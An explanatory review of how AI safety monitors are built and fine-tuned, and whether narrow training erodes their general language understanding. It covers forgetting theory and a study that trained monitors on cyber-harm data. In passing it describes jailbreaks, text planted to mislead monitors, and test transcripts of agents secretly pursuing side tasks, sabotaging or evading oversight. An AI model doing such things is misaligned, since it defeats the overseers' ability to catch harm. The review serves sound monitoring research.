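# Narrow fine-tuning of safety monitors and the loss of general language understanding

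## Safety monitors and what fine-tuning does to them

A safety monitor is a model that judges whether text or an action by an AI system breaks a written policy. The policy usually lists and defines categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm or help with cyberattacks. Companies that offer large language models use monitors to check users' requests, the models' replies and the steps taken by AI agents, which are models that call tools and carry out long tasks on their own. When a monitor flags something, the company may refuse the request, cut off the reply, or pass the exchange to a human reviewer or a slower, more careful model.

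Most monitors start from a language model that has learned a lot about language from broad text. Developers often fine-tune this model, continuing its training on a narrower set of texts labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Accuracy on similar texts usually goes up. The effect on the model's general understanding of language is less clear, and the monitor needs that understanding when the policy changes or a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar form.

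### Three ways to build a monitor

The quickest monitor to set up is a prompted classifier, a general-purpose language model that receives the policy as instructions and gets no extra training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they do this at Google DeepMind. They append the user's text to a fixed detection prompt, pass both to the model and parse its answer. An operator can add a new rule by editing the prompt. Running the monitor is expensive, though, because every message also goes through a second large model. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the one it monitors.

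A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled safe and unsafe examples. It costs more up front than a general-purpose model, because developers must collect the labels and run the training, but less to use, because it can be small. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists prices per million tokens (word pieces) of $2.00 for input and $10.00 for output with the general-purpose GPT-6.1-Sol. The prices for the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B are $0.04 and $0.14, based on the going rate for the model it was built from. Guard models can still be expensive at scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screened both requests and replies, added about 23% to computing costs.

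The third kind of monitor, a probe, is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of the model already serving the user, which are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Developers train the probe and leave the model's own weights unchanged. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the only extra computation is running the probe. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than language-model classifiers. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports a total overhead of 0.82 to 2.26% on a model with 122 billion parameters. The most elaborate probe in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) ran more than twice as fast as even a small separate guard model of 780 million parameters and used a gigabyte less memory.

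Probes have also become accurate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared a probe with a prompted classifier built on the model Kimi K3, allowing each to flag at most 5% of harmless validation material. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the prompted classifier caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the serving model's output by 0.6%. The probe had learned from over a million labelled passages and Kimi K3 from none, so training data explains part of the difference in accuracy. However, the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Probes also require access to the serving model's activations, so anyone who rents a model through an interface that returns only text cannot use them.

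Large companies tend to combine the three. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and sends only doubtful cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and passed about 8% of inputs to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though with wide error bars. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe as the first stage and a probe paired with a guard model as the second. This took less than one-fortieth of the compute needed for a single guard model that checked every exchange.

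### Why builders fine-tune

Developers usually move from prompting to specialised models because of deployment cost and delay. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), cites both reasons, along with the need for strict adherence to policy. Some developers find even guard models too slow. According to *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters write their verdicts as text, one token at a time. The GLiGuard classifier has 0.3 billion parameters and scores all categories in one pass. It handles up to 16 times as many inputs in the same time, with competitive accuracy.

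Builders also want the same text to get the same label every time. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which one model rated an implicitly abusive sentence harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. Fine-tuning can reduce this inconsistency. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) asked a model for its verdict as "0" or "1" and then as "yes" or "no", and the two sets of answers agreed more closely after fine-tuning. The safety training of general-purpose models can also interfere with neutral judgement.

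The remaining motive is robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate evasion. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, recounts Anthropic's evaluation of its first Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. This result shows that trained monitors help a great deal, but it doesn't show how well a good prompted classifier would have done on the same attacks.

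### How a guard model learns

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, began with Llama2-7b, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it inputs with four parts:

- the policy, as numbered categories with descriptions of what each one forbids and allows
- the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
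- the conversation
- the required format of the answer

The monitor's answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token. If the answer is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. The probability of the first token also serves as a score, so an operator can choose the threshold for flagging content. Meta's in-house experts labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under six harm categories. Training used three quarters of these and ran for 500 steps, about one pass through the data.

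Inan and colleagues wanted the model to apply whichever policy it received, so they altered some of the examples. In some they deleted categories that the conversation did not violate. In others they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". The same conversation could therefore be unsafe under one policy and safe under another, and a model that ignored the policy would get some of these examples wrong. They also shuffled the category numbers to stop the model from memorising them.

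Many later monitors reduce the answer to one token. Martin and Roger's prompts contain the criteria, then a transcript, then a request to reply "1" if the transcript meets the criteria and "0" if it does not. *Shieldstral* (2026) puts a plain question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and trains the model to answer "yes" or "no". Call the whole prompt *x* and the correct label *y*. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training loss for the example is

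L = −log p(*y* | *x*)

The loss is about 0.11 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives that label a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training examples.

Martin and Roger mask every token except the label, so the model processes the policy and the transcript, but its predictions of their words do not count towards the loss. A transcript thousands of words long supplies only one graded prediction. In pretraining, practically every token is a graded prediction, which is how the model learned so much about language. The monitor's loss has no term for summarising, translating or following other instructions, so any change in those abilities is a side effect. These effects may include catastrophic forgetting (the loss of an earlier ability) or reliance on a shortcut (a feature that merely happens to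 predict the label in the training data).

In use, *Shieldstral* compares only the two possible answers. With z_yes and z_no for the model's raw scores for the two tokens, the monitor's score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

and the monitor flags the input when *s* exceeds 0.5.

The basic design has lasted. The guard models that *Opir* (2026) reviews are all text-generating models fine-tuned to produce verdicts, typically with the policy in the prompt. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same design for Alibaba's guard models, with an extra line that records whether a reply was a refusal. The amount of data has changed most. *Shieldstral* used about 54.1 million samples, with randomly varied wordings of the instructions and questions. The starting models below, several of which *ExpGuard* (2026) lists, matter for working out what fine-tuning changed.

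| Guard model | Year | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama2-7b |
| Aegis-Guard | 2024 | Llama Guard |
| WildGuard | 2024 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 2025 | Qwen3-8B |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | Ministral-3B |

Other current examples are Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. This reasoning is slow, so OpenAI's in-house counterpart uses smaller classifiers to select what it examines, as *Exstill* reports.

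Developers have two main ways to change the weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, so each new guard model is another complete copy of the network. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the value Martin and Roger used, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three.

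B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Afterwards the developer can fold BA into W₀ without slowing the monitor, and can subtract it to recover the original. But while BA is in place, it changes the output of every layer it is added to, so the monitor can lose old abilities even though W₀ was frozen during training.

### How to score a monitor

Most monitors produce a score, and the threshold is the value above which the monitor flags the input. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful and 900 harmless inputs, and at some threshold a monitor gives these results:

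| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags, here 80/100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 45/900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, 80/125, or 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.71.

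Precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the test set. In real traffic, perhaps one input in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 inputs, the same monitor would then catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 4,995 harmless ones, giving a precision under 2%. Operators therefore work at very low false positive rates, and Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

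AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. If two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Fine-tuning may lower all of a model's scores without changing their order. Recall at a threshold of 0.5 then collapses while AUC stays the same, and a new threshold would repair the monitor. If AUC falls as well, the model has become worse at telling harmful from harmless inputs, and changing the threshold will not fix that.

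For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger use logAUC, a variant of AUC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower end. Inan and colleagues use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Like precision, AUPRC changes with the share of harmful inputs.

### Four abilities within general language understanding

A fine-tuned monitor can keep one part of its language understanding and lose another. Martin and Roger's fine-tuned models did as well as before on general benchmarks and coped with a reworded prompt, but they sometimes kept answering the question they were trained on when the prompt asked a different one. A single overall score would hide this failure, so it is more useful to test four abilities separately.

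The broadest ability is doing unrelated language tasks, such as summarising an article or answering exam questions. Martin and Roger tested it with IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, and MMLU-Pro, which contains exam questions on many subjects. Monitors don't answer exam questions in deployment, so a loss here matters mostly as a sign of wider damage.

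Following a changed instruction is much closer to a monitor's job, because operators rewrite the policy or ask something new about the same kind of text, and the verdicts should change to match. After training models to detect harm, Martin and Roger showed them similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. Another test is to delete a category from the policy and check whether the monitor stops flagging content that is now allowed, as Llama Guard's altered examples were meant to teach it to do.

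A monitor sometimes has to recognise the same meaning in a new form, such as a paraphrase, a translation, slang, a different transcript layout or a long document with a harmful request deep inside it. The policy and the correct verdict are the same for each version, so a tester can compare the monitor's answers pair by pair. PolyGuardPrompts, one of the test sets in *PGuard*, does something similar on a larger scale with prompts in 17 languages.

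Harms absent from the training data are the hardest for a monitor to judge, because it has to rely on a definition in the prompt and on what it learned before fine-tuning. Martin and Roger trained models on conversations about cyberattacks and tested them on transcripts of AI agents that had secretly taken on side tasks. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on other organisations' policies. Its AUPRC for prompts was 0.945 on Meta's own test set, 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

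The test sets differ in difficulty, so that decline doesn't measure how much understanding fine-tuning destroyed. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored only 0.588 on ToxicChat. Measuring that loss requires testing the starting model on the same texts, which Inan and colleagues tried. Without fine-tuning, Llama2-7b produced only malformed answers, so they entered its score as zero. Today's starting models can usually follow a classification prompt, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible.

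## Theory: why narrow training can damage or hide earlier abilities

Comparing a monitor with its starting model can show that fine-tuning made it worse at something, but not why. Training may have overwritten the weights that supported the ability, or the ability may remain in the model but go unused. The cause matters because an operator can repair a hidden ability far more easily than a destroyed one.

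### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a problem they called catastrophic interference, now better known as catastrophic forgetting. A neural network that has learned one task abruptly loses it when trained on a second. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that this happens because the weights that matter for the first task change to serve the second. The new loss has no term for the old task, so training can change any weight if doing so lowers the new loss. A network trained on both tasks mixed together doesn't forget, because the loss covers both.

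Forgetting isn't inevitable even without the old data. A large network can usually solve a task with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a good setting for the new task close to the old one. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues supplied a reason with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

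- L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on the new task, B. For a monitor it would be the average of −log p(*y* | *x*) over the labelled examples.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight number i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of training on the old task, A.
- Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight.
- λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

Fᵢ comes from a quantity called the Fisher information. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes the usual estimate, which is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct answers with respect to the weight, averaged over a sample of old data. Fᵢ is large if a small change to the weight would change those probabilities a lot.

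The penalty works like a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. With λ = 1, moving a weight 0.1 from its old value adds a penalty of 0.05 if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.00005 if Fᵢ is 0.01. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where each new task shuffled the pixels in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Making every spring equally stiff protected those tasks better but left the weights too little freedom to learn the new one. When Fᵢ set the stiffness, the network learned the new task and still performed well on the earlier ones.

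### Feature distortion

A fine-tuned model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs without any change to the weights that handle them. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) split a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns the input into useful internal quantities, and a head, the last layer, which turns those quantities into an answer.

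A very small model is enough to show the problem. Let the prediction be v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) and the true answer x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has already found the right features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the head is new and starts at v = 0.2. The only training input is (1, 0), with the correct answer 1. The model predicts 0.2, so the error e = vb₁ − 1 is −0.8. Leaving out a constant factor, the gradients of the squared error are

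- e·b₁ for v
- e·v for b₁
- 0 for b₂, because x₂ is 0 in the training input

Gradient descent therefore raises v and b₁ and leaves b₂ unchanged. When the steps are very small, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts, so b₁² − v² stays at its initial value, 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. Training stops when vb₁ = 1. These two equations give v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.26.

The model is now exactly right on (1, 0). On (0, 1) it predicts vb₂ = 0.79 when the answer is 1. If the developer had trained only the head, v would have risen to 1 and the model would have been right on both inputs.

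Training left b₂ unchanged, but the head settled at a value that suits the altered b₁ and no longer matches b₂. Stopping early wouldn't help, because v climbs from 0.2 to 0.79 during training and gives a worse answer on (0, 1) at every earlier point. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks: throughout training, the error outside the training inputs stays above a bound that depends on how far the head started from its correct value. Starting the head at its correct value avoids the problem, and some training methods use this fact.

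Real networks behaved similarly. Averaged over several image datasets, full fine-tuning reached 85.1% accuracy on familiar data, and training only the head reached 82.9%. On ten tests with shifted data, such as photographs instead of sketches, full fine-tuning scored 59.3% and head-only training scored 66.2%. Full fine-tuning did better on two of the ten, where the new images closely resembled the old ones. It also did better when the pretrained features were weak.

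Training a probe changes only the head, so under this theory probes should handle unfamiliar inputs better than fully fine-tuned monitors, provided the serving model's features already separate harmful from harmless text. The theory's prediction for guard models is less clear. Kumar and colleagues assume a head that starts at random or at zero, whereas a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" reuses the starting model's output weights for those words. If the starting model can follow a classification prompt, its head is already close to a good value, and fine-tuning should distort the features less than it would in a guard model with a new classification layer.

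### Shortcuts

Training can also teach the wrong rule from the start. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to classify pictures as stars or moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the stars and moons moved to other corners, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

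The same thing has happened with medical scans. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the share of patients with the disease differs between hospitals.

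A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. This matters for safety monitors, whose harmful and harmless examples often come from different sources. If a company generated all the harmful prompts with a language model and took the harmless ones from real customers, a monitor could get most labels right from writing style alone.

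A model can also learn to ignore the policy. If every training example contains the same policy text, that text gives no information about which label is correct, so a model that ignores it can reach the same loss as one that applies it. Training then doesn't teach the model to follow the policy or protect any ability to do so that it had before. Llama Guard's altered examples, in which deleting a category from the policy changes the correct label, were designed to prevent this.

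*Narrow finetuning is different*, a post by AI safety researchers, describes the general problem as underspecification. The loss doesn't cover behaviour outside the narrow data, so training can leave the model with many kinds of odd behaviour there. The post also raises the worry that narrow training makes its own subject too prominent in the model. One of its authors had fine-tuned models to believe false facts and found that they brought up those facts in barely related conversations. In an informal check, traces of the facts appeared in the models' middle layers before anyone had asked about them. Adding generic text to the training data made the facts less prominent. A monitor with the same problem would too readily detect its harm categories, which would raise its false positive rate.

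### Abilities that remain but don't show

A model can fail at a task while still having everything it needs to do it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented biographies to control exactly what the model knew. They pretrained a language model on 100,000 fictitious people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

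To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Retraining could not have taught it the second half's birthdays and employers, yet its accuracy on them returned to nearly 100% when retraining came after the first 150 steps, and to 96% when it came at the end of training. Zheng and colleagues concluded that performance depends on both knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task, and that training on the new people had mostly disrupted the alignment. Similarly, ten fine-tuning examples cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on a safety test from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%.

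Specialisation to an output format is a simple case of lost alignment. The model learns to answer in one form and then uses it even when the prompt asks for something else. Suppose a starting model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a raw score of 8, "Lyon" 4 and "safe" 1. Monitor training then adds 9 to the score of "safe", even on unrelated questions like this one. The model now answers "safe", which scores 10, although it still ranks Paris above Lyon. A prompt that makes this increase small enough could restore the correct answer. Suhas Kotha and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the prompt can restore capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to remove.

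Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how such a shift can arise. They too used invented biographies, but split the possible answers, such as cities, in half. Some of the old facts, called set A, had answers in one half, and all the new facts had answers in the other. During training on the new facts, recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered without more training on those facts, and then slowly declined.

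The collapse occurred because all the questions about hometowns have nearly the same wording, so a weight update for one of them also moves the model's internal representations of the others. The new answers lay in a single region, and the updates pushed every representation towards it, while the old facts kept their positions relative to one another. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the collapse disappeared. Only the slow decline remained, which came from separate small changes to individual facts.

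The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length. If the vectors share a large common shift, rescaling shrinks the part of each vector that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with them too, so training reduces it.

In OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, this recovery happened only when the new facts were arbitrary. When they were about real products, whose type helps predict the manufacturer, the common shift remained useful for the new task and the old facts stayed hidden. Removing the single strongest direction from each weight matrix's update recovered most of the old facts. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

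### Lost, hidden or never learned

These results suggest sorting a fine-tuned monitor's failures by what happened to the ability.

| State of the ability | What happened | What a tester would find |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Training changed the weights that supported it | The starting model succeeds, and neither a new prompt, a probe nor brief retraining restores the ability |
| Hidden | The model still holds the information but doesn't use it for this prompt | The starting model succeeds, and at least one of those methods restores the ability |
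| Never learned | Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning taught it | The starting model fails as well |

A monitor that takes a shortcut, such as judging by writing style, never learned the intended rule from its labels. Its starting model may have been able to apply the policy, in which case fine-tuning also hid or destroyed that ability.

Studies of image classifiers suggest that hiding is common. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) separates "shallow" forgetting, in the output layer, from "deep" forgetting, in the features beneath it. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting as long as training included a few old examples. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual visual features through later training. Many seemed to vanish, but a linear transformation of the network's new activations recovered a large share of them. None met the strictest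 criterion for loss, though this required that a classifier be unable to predict the feature's presence at all. Under ordinary training, the features also became harder to read as the network learned more tasks.

Recovery tests can mistake a lost ability for a hidden one, because retraining can teach the ability again. Zheng and colleagues ruled this out by retraining on some people and testing on others. It is harder to rule out for a monitor, because a few examples of a new policy may teach the model what the policy means.

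A hidden ability doesn't help users until someone restores it. A monitor that misses a harmful message has still failed them, even if a probe could have found the harm in its activations.

### What predicts forgetting in language models

Many developers expect LoRA to forget less than full fine-tuning because it changes the model in a more restricted way. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B, measuring forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 and a LoRA model of rank 64 scored 0.509. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256. At low ranks LoRA also learned less about programming, so it forgot less partly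 because it changed the model less overall.

Later results are mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more when they trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. They used one learning rate for every method, while Biderman and colleagues tuned it separately for each, so the two comparisons aren't equivalent. Still, using LoRA doesn't by itself guarantee that a monitor keeps its old abilities.

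The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has a more consistent effect. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters. At the same training loss, models trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal features had rotated further from those of the starting model. In their account, a step twice as large changes the features about twice as much but lowers the loss by less than twice as much, so reaching a given loss in large steps changes the features more along the way.

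Whether a model loses earlier abilities can also depend on its spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a very small model on a mix of English and Spanish, using 17,000 tokens per parameter, and found that it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with far less pretraining could improve without this loss, provided that training penalized changes to its earlier predictions.

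Another candidate is the distance between the fine-tuned model and its starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities for each output *y* and π the fine-tuned model's, the divergence for an input *x* is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(*y* | *x*) log [π₀(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*)]

The KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model is zero when the two agree completely, and grows when the fine-tuned model gives little probability to outputs that the starting model considered likely. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over inputs from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without data from earlier tasks.

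This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) in a small image experiment and 71% in language models with about 3 billion parameters. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58%, and measures of change in the activations for 52 to 55%. These lower figures seem to conflict with the learning-rate results, where rotation of the features accompanied forgetting. But Rofin and colleagues varied the learning rate within one training method, while Shenfeld and colleagues compared different methods and used a different measure of change.

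The distance also explained why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in tests by Shenfeld and colleagues. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of good answers that the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. Supervised training pulls the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains. When they ran supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to the starting model's own predictions, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

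Other groups have mostly found a weaker relationship between distance and forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) does support the relationship. When safety-trained models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, their safety and helpfulness both fell as the distance grew, though less in larger models. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six models per comparison. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), distance tracked forgetting under one training method but showed no association with it under another. A large distance is a reason to test a monitor more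 thoroughly, but a monitor may also have lost abilities when the distance is small.

### Predictions for a monitor trained on one token

A safety monitor's labels take up very little of a model's capacity. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so the labels on *Shieldstral*'s 54.1 million examples carry at most 54.1 million bits. Marek and colleagues estimate that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 6 billion bits for a model with 3 billion parameters. Such a monitor is therefore unlikely to forget earlier abilities for lack of room. The learning rate, the length of training and the choice of examples seem more likely causes.

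Fine-tuning should do more damage when the starting model gives the correct labels low probability. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct label to 0.99. The KL divergence is about 0.14 if the starting probability was 0.9, and about 3.8 if it was 0.1. A monitor should therefore forget more if its policy permits things most people would call harmful, or forbids things they wouldn't, than if its policy matches ordinary ideas of harm.

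Reinforcement learning may protect earlier abilities less in monitors that give a one-token verdict than it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Its advantage there came from choosing among many correct outputs, and these monitors have only one correct output for each input. Monitors that write out their reasoning first have more to choose from.

Monitor training also resembles the conditions under which Palit and colleagues saw abilities become hidden. The prompts share a template, and the answers use only a tiny part of the vocabulary. Features common to many harmful texts keep helping the model predict the label, much as product types kept helping to predict manufacturers, so the shift might never reverse. On this account, a fine-tuned monitor should have the most trouble with prompts that look like its training prompts but ask for something different. It should have less trouble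 with prompts for unrelated tasks in a different layout.

AUC can help distinguish a uniform shift in scores from deeper damage. It stays the same if training moves all the scores together, but should fall if training has altered how the monitor represents particular kinds of harm.

None of these theories predicts how large the effect is. The experiments behind them measured forgetting with exam questions, common-sense puzzles, pictures and invented biographies, and none trained a model to apply a written policy. Fine-tuning might improve performance on an unseen policy if practice at applying one set of rules carries over to another. Only tests on actual monitors can show whether any such gain outweighs the losses.

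## One model tested before and after monitor training

The most direct way to see how monitor training changes a model is to run the same tests before and after. Four studies from 2026 do this, and their results appear to disagree. One model with 8 billion parameters kept almost exactly the same scores on general tests. Another, with 0.2 billion, seems to have lost 11 or 12 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary text classification. The larger model was still harmed, though, because similar training also taught models to ignore some of their instructions.

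### Martin and Roger's training set-up

Martin and Roger wanted to know whether training on one classification task makes a model better at others. They used three Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. The training data came from four sources:

- **Cyber harm:** about 50,000 synthetic conversations, with a label for whether the user wants help with an attack, a fraud or something similar
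- **Chemical harm:** about 50,000 synthetic conversations of the same kind about dangerous chemicals
- **Agent transcripts:** records of AI agents doing coding tasks, some of which also take a dangerous action that nobody asked for
- **Film reviews:** 25,000 reviews from IMDB, labelled positive or negative, as a deliberately unrelated task

The 4,000 agent transcripts came from four simulated environments. Martin and Roger used two for training and kept the other two for testing. Another test used 1,500 pieces of written reasoning about biology questions. In some of these, the model was also secretly working on a maths problem.

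A language model wrote the cyber-harm conversations, with instructions to vary them and avoid grey areas. The monitors therefore trained mostly on cases where it was obvious whether the user wanted to hurt someone.

Martin and Roger trained the models to give one-token verdicts, using rank-32 LoRA in every attention and feed-forward layer. They chose the learning rate that gave the best results on the agent test after training on agent transcripts. This probably inflated those results slightly, and models trained on the other datasets might have done better with a learning rate chosen for each dataset.

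### Gains on tasks outside the training data

On held-out agent transcripts, training on cyber harm alone improved the model about 75% as much as training on other agent transcripts did. For example, if training on agent transcripts raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.92, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.89. The prompt also changed between training and testing. The training question was whether to block a user's request, and the test question was whether an AI had pursued side tasks, sabotaged something or evaded oversight.

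Cyber harm, the training topic closest to the agent test, transferred best. Training on film reviews helped a surprising amount with the hidden maths problems. Martin and Roger partly attribute this to the starting model's badly calibrated scores on that test, though shifting all the scores equally wouldn't change the AUC.

Cyber-harm data remained useful even when agent transcripts were available. Martin and Roger kept the number of transcripts fixed and added increasing numbers of cyber-harm conversations, each with its own prompt. Performance on both agent transcripts and hidden reasoning was still improving when the cyber-harm examples outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1. Despite this imbalance, the model did not become solely a cyber-harm detector.

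In some of the cyber-harm conversations, the user's message contained text meant to mislead the monitor. Training on these conversations also made the model harder to mislead with similar text in an agent's messages, although the size of the effect depended on the learning rate.

The training also improved the verdicts that the model gave after reasoning, although the training had not included this mode. For Qwen3-8B trained only on cyber harm, AUC in this mode rose from 0.84 to 0.94. To find the source of such gains, Martin and Roger had models judge each agent transcript eight times. The starting model detected the agent's side task in some attempts and missed it in others, whereas a fine-tuned model mentioned it in nearly all. The fine-tuned model also gave higher suspicion scores when it detected a side task. Its scores for harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the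 cut-off.

A further experiment suggests that much of this ability was already in the model. Martin and Roger asked the model to label the data by reasoning, trained it to give the same labels in one token, and repeated the process with the improved model. After five rounds, it performed almost as well as a model trained on the correct labels. It trained only on its own labels, so the training must mainly have taught it to use what it had learned earlier more reliably.

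The model's summaries also improved. Some monitoring systems summarise long transcripts before judging them, and a summary that leaves out a dangerous action can hide it from every later step. After training on agent transcripts, the model mentioned the side task in its summaries more often and called it suspicious more often. After training on cyber harm, it mentioned the side task as often as before but called it suspicious more often. The prompt asked the model to look for side tasks and sabotage, so these results are little evidence of how well it would summarise a news article.

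These gains may depend on the kind of model. In a preliminary trial with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model built to reason before it answers, one-token training greatly improved immediate answers, but the gains were small and inconsistent when the model reasoned first.

### Unchanged scores on general tests

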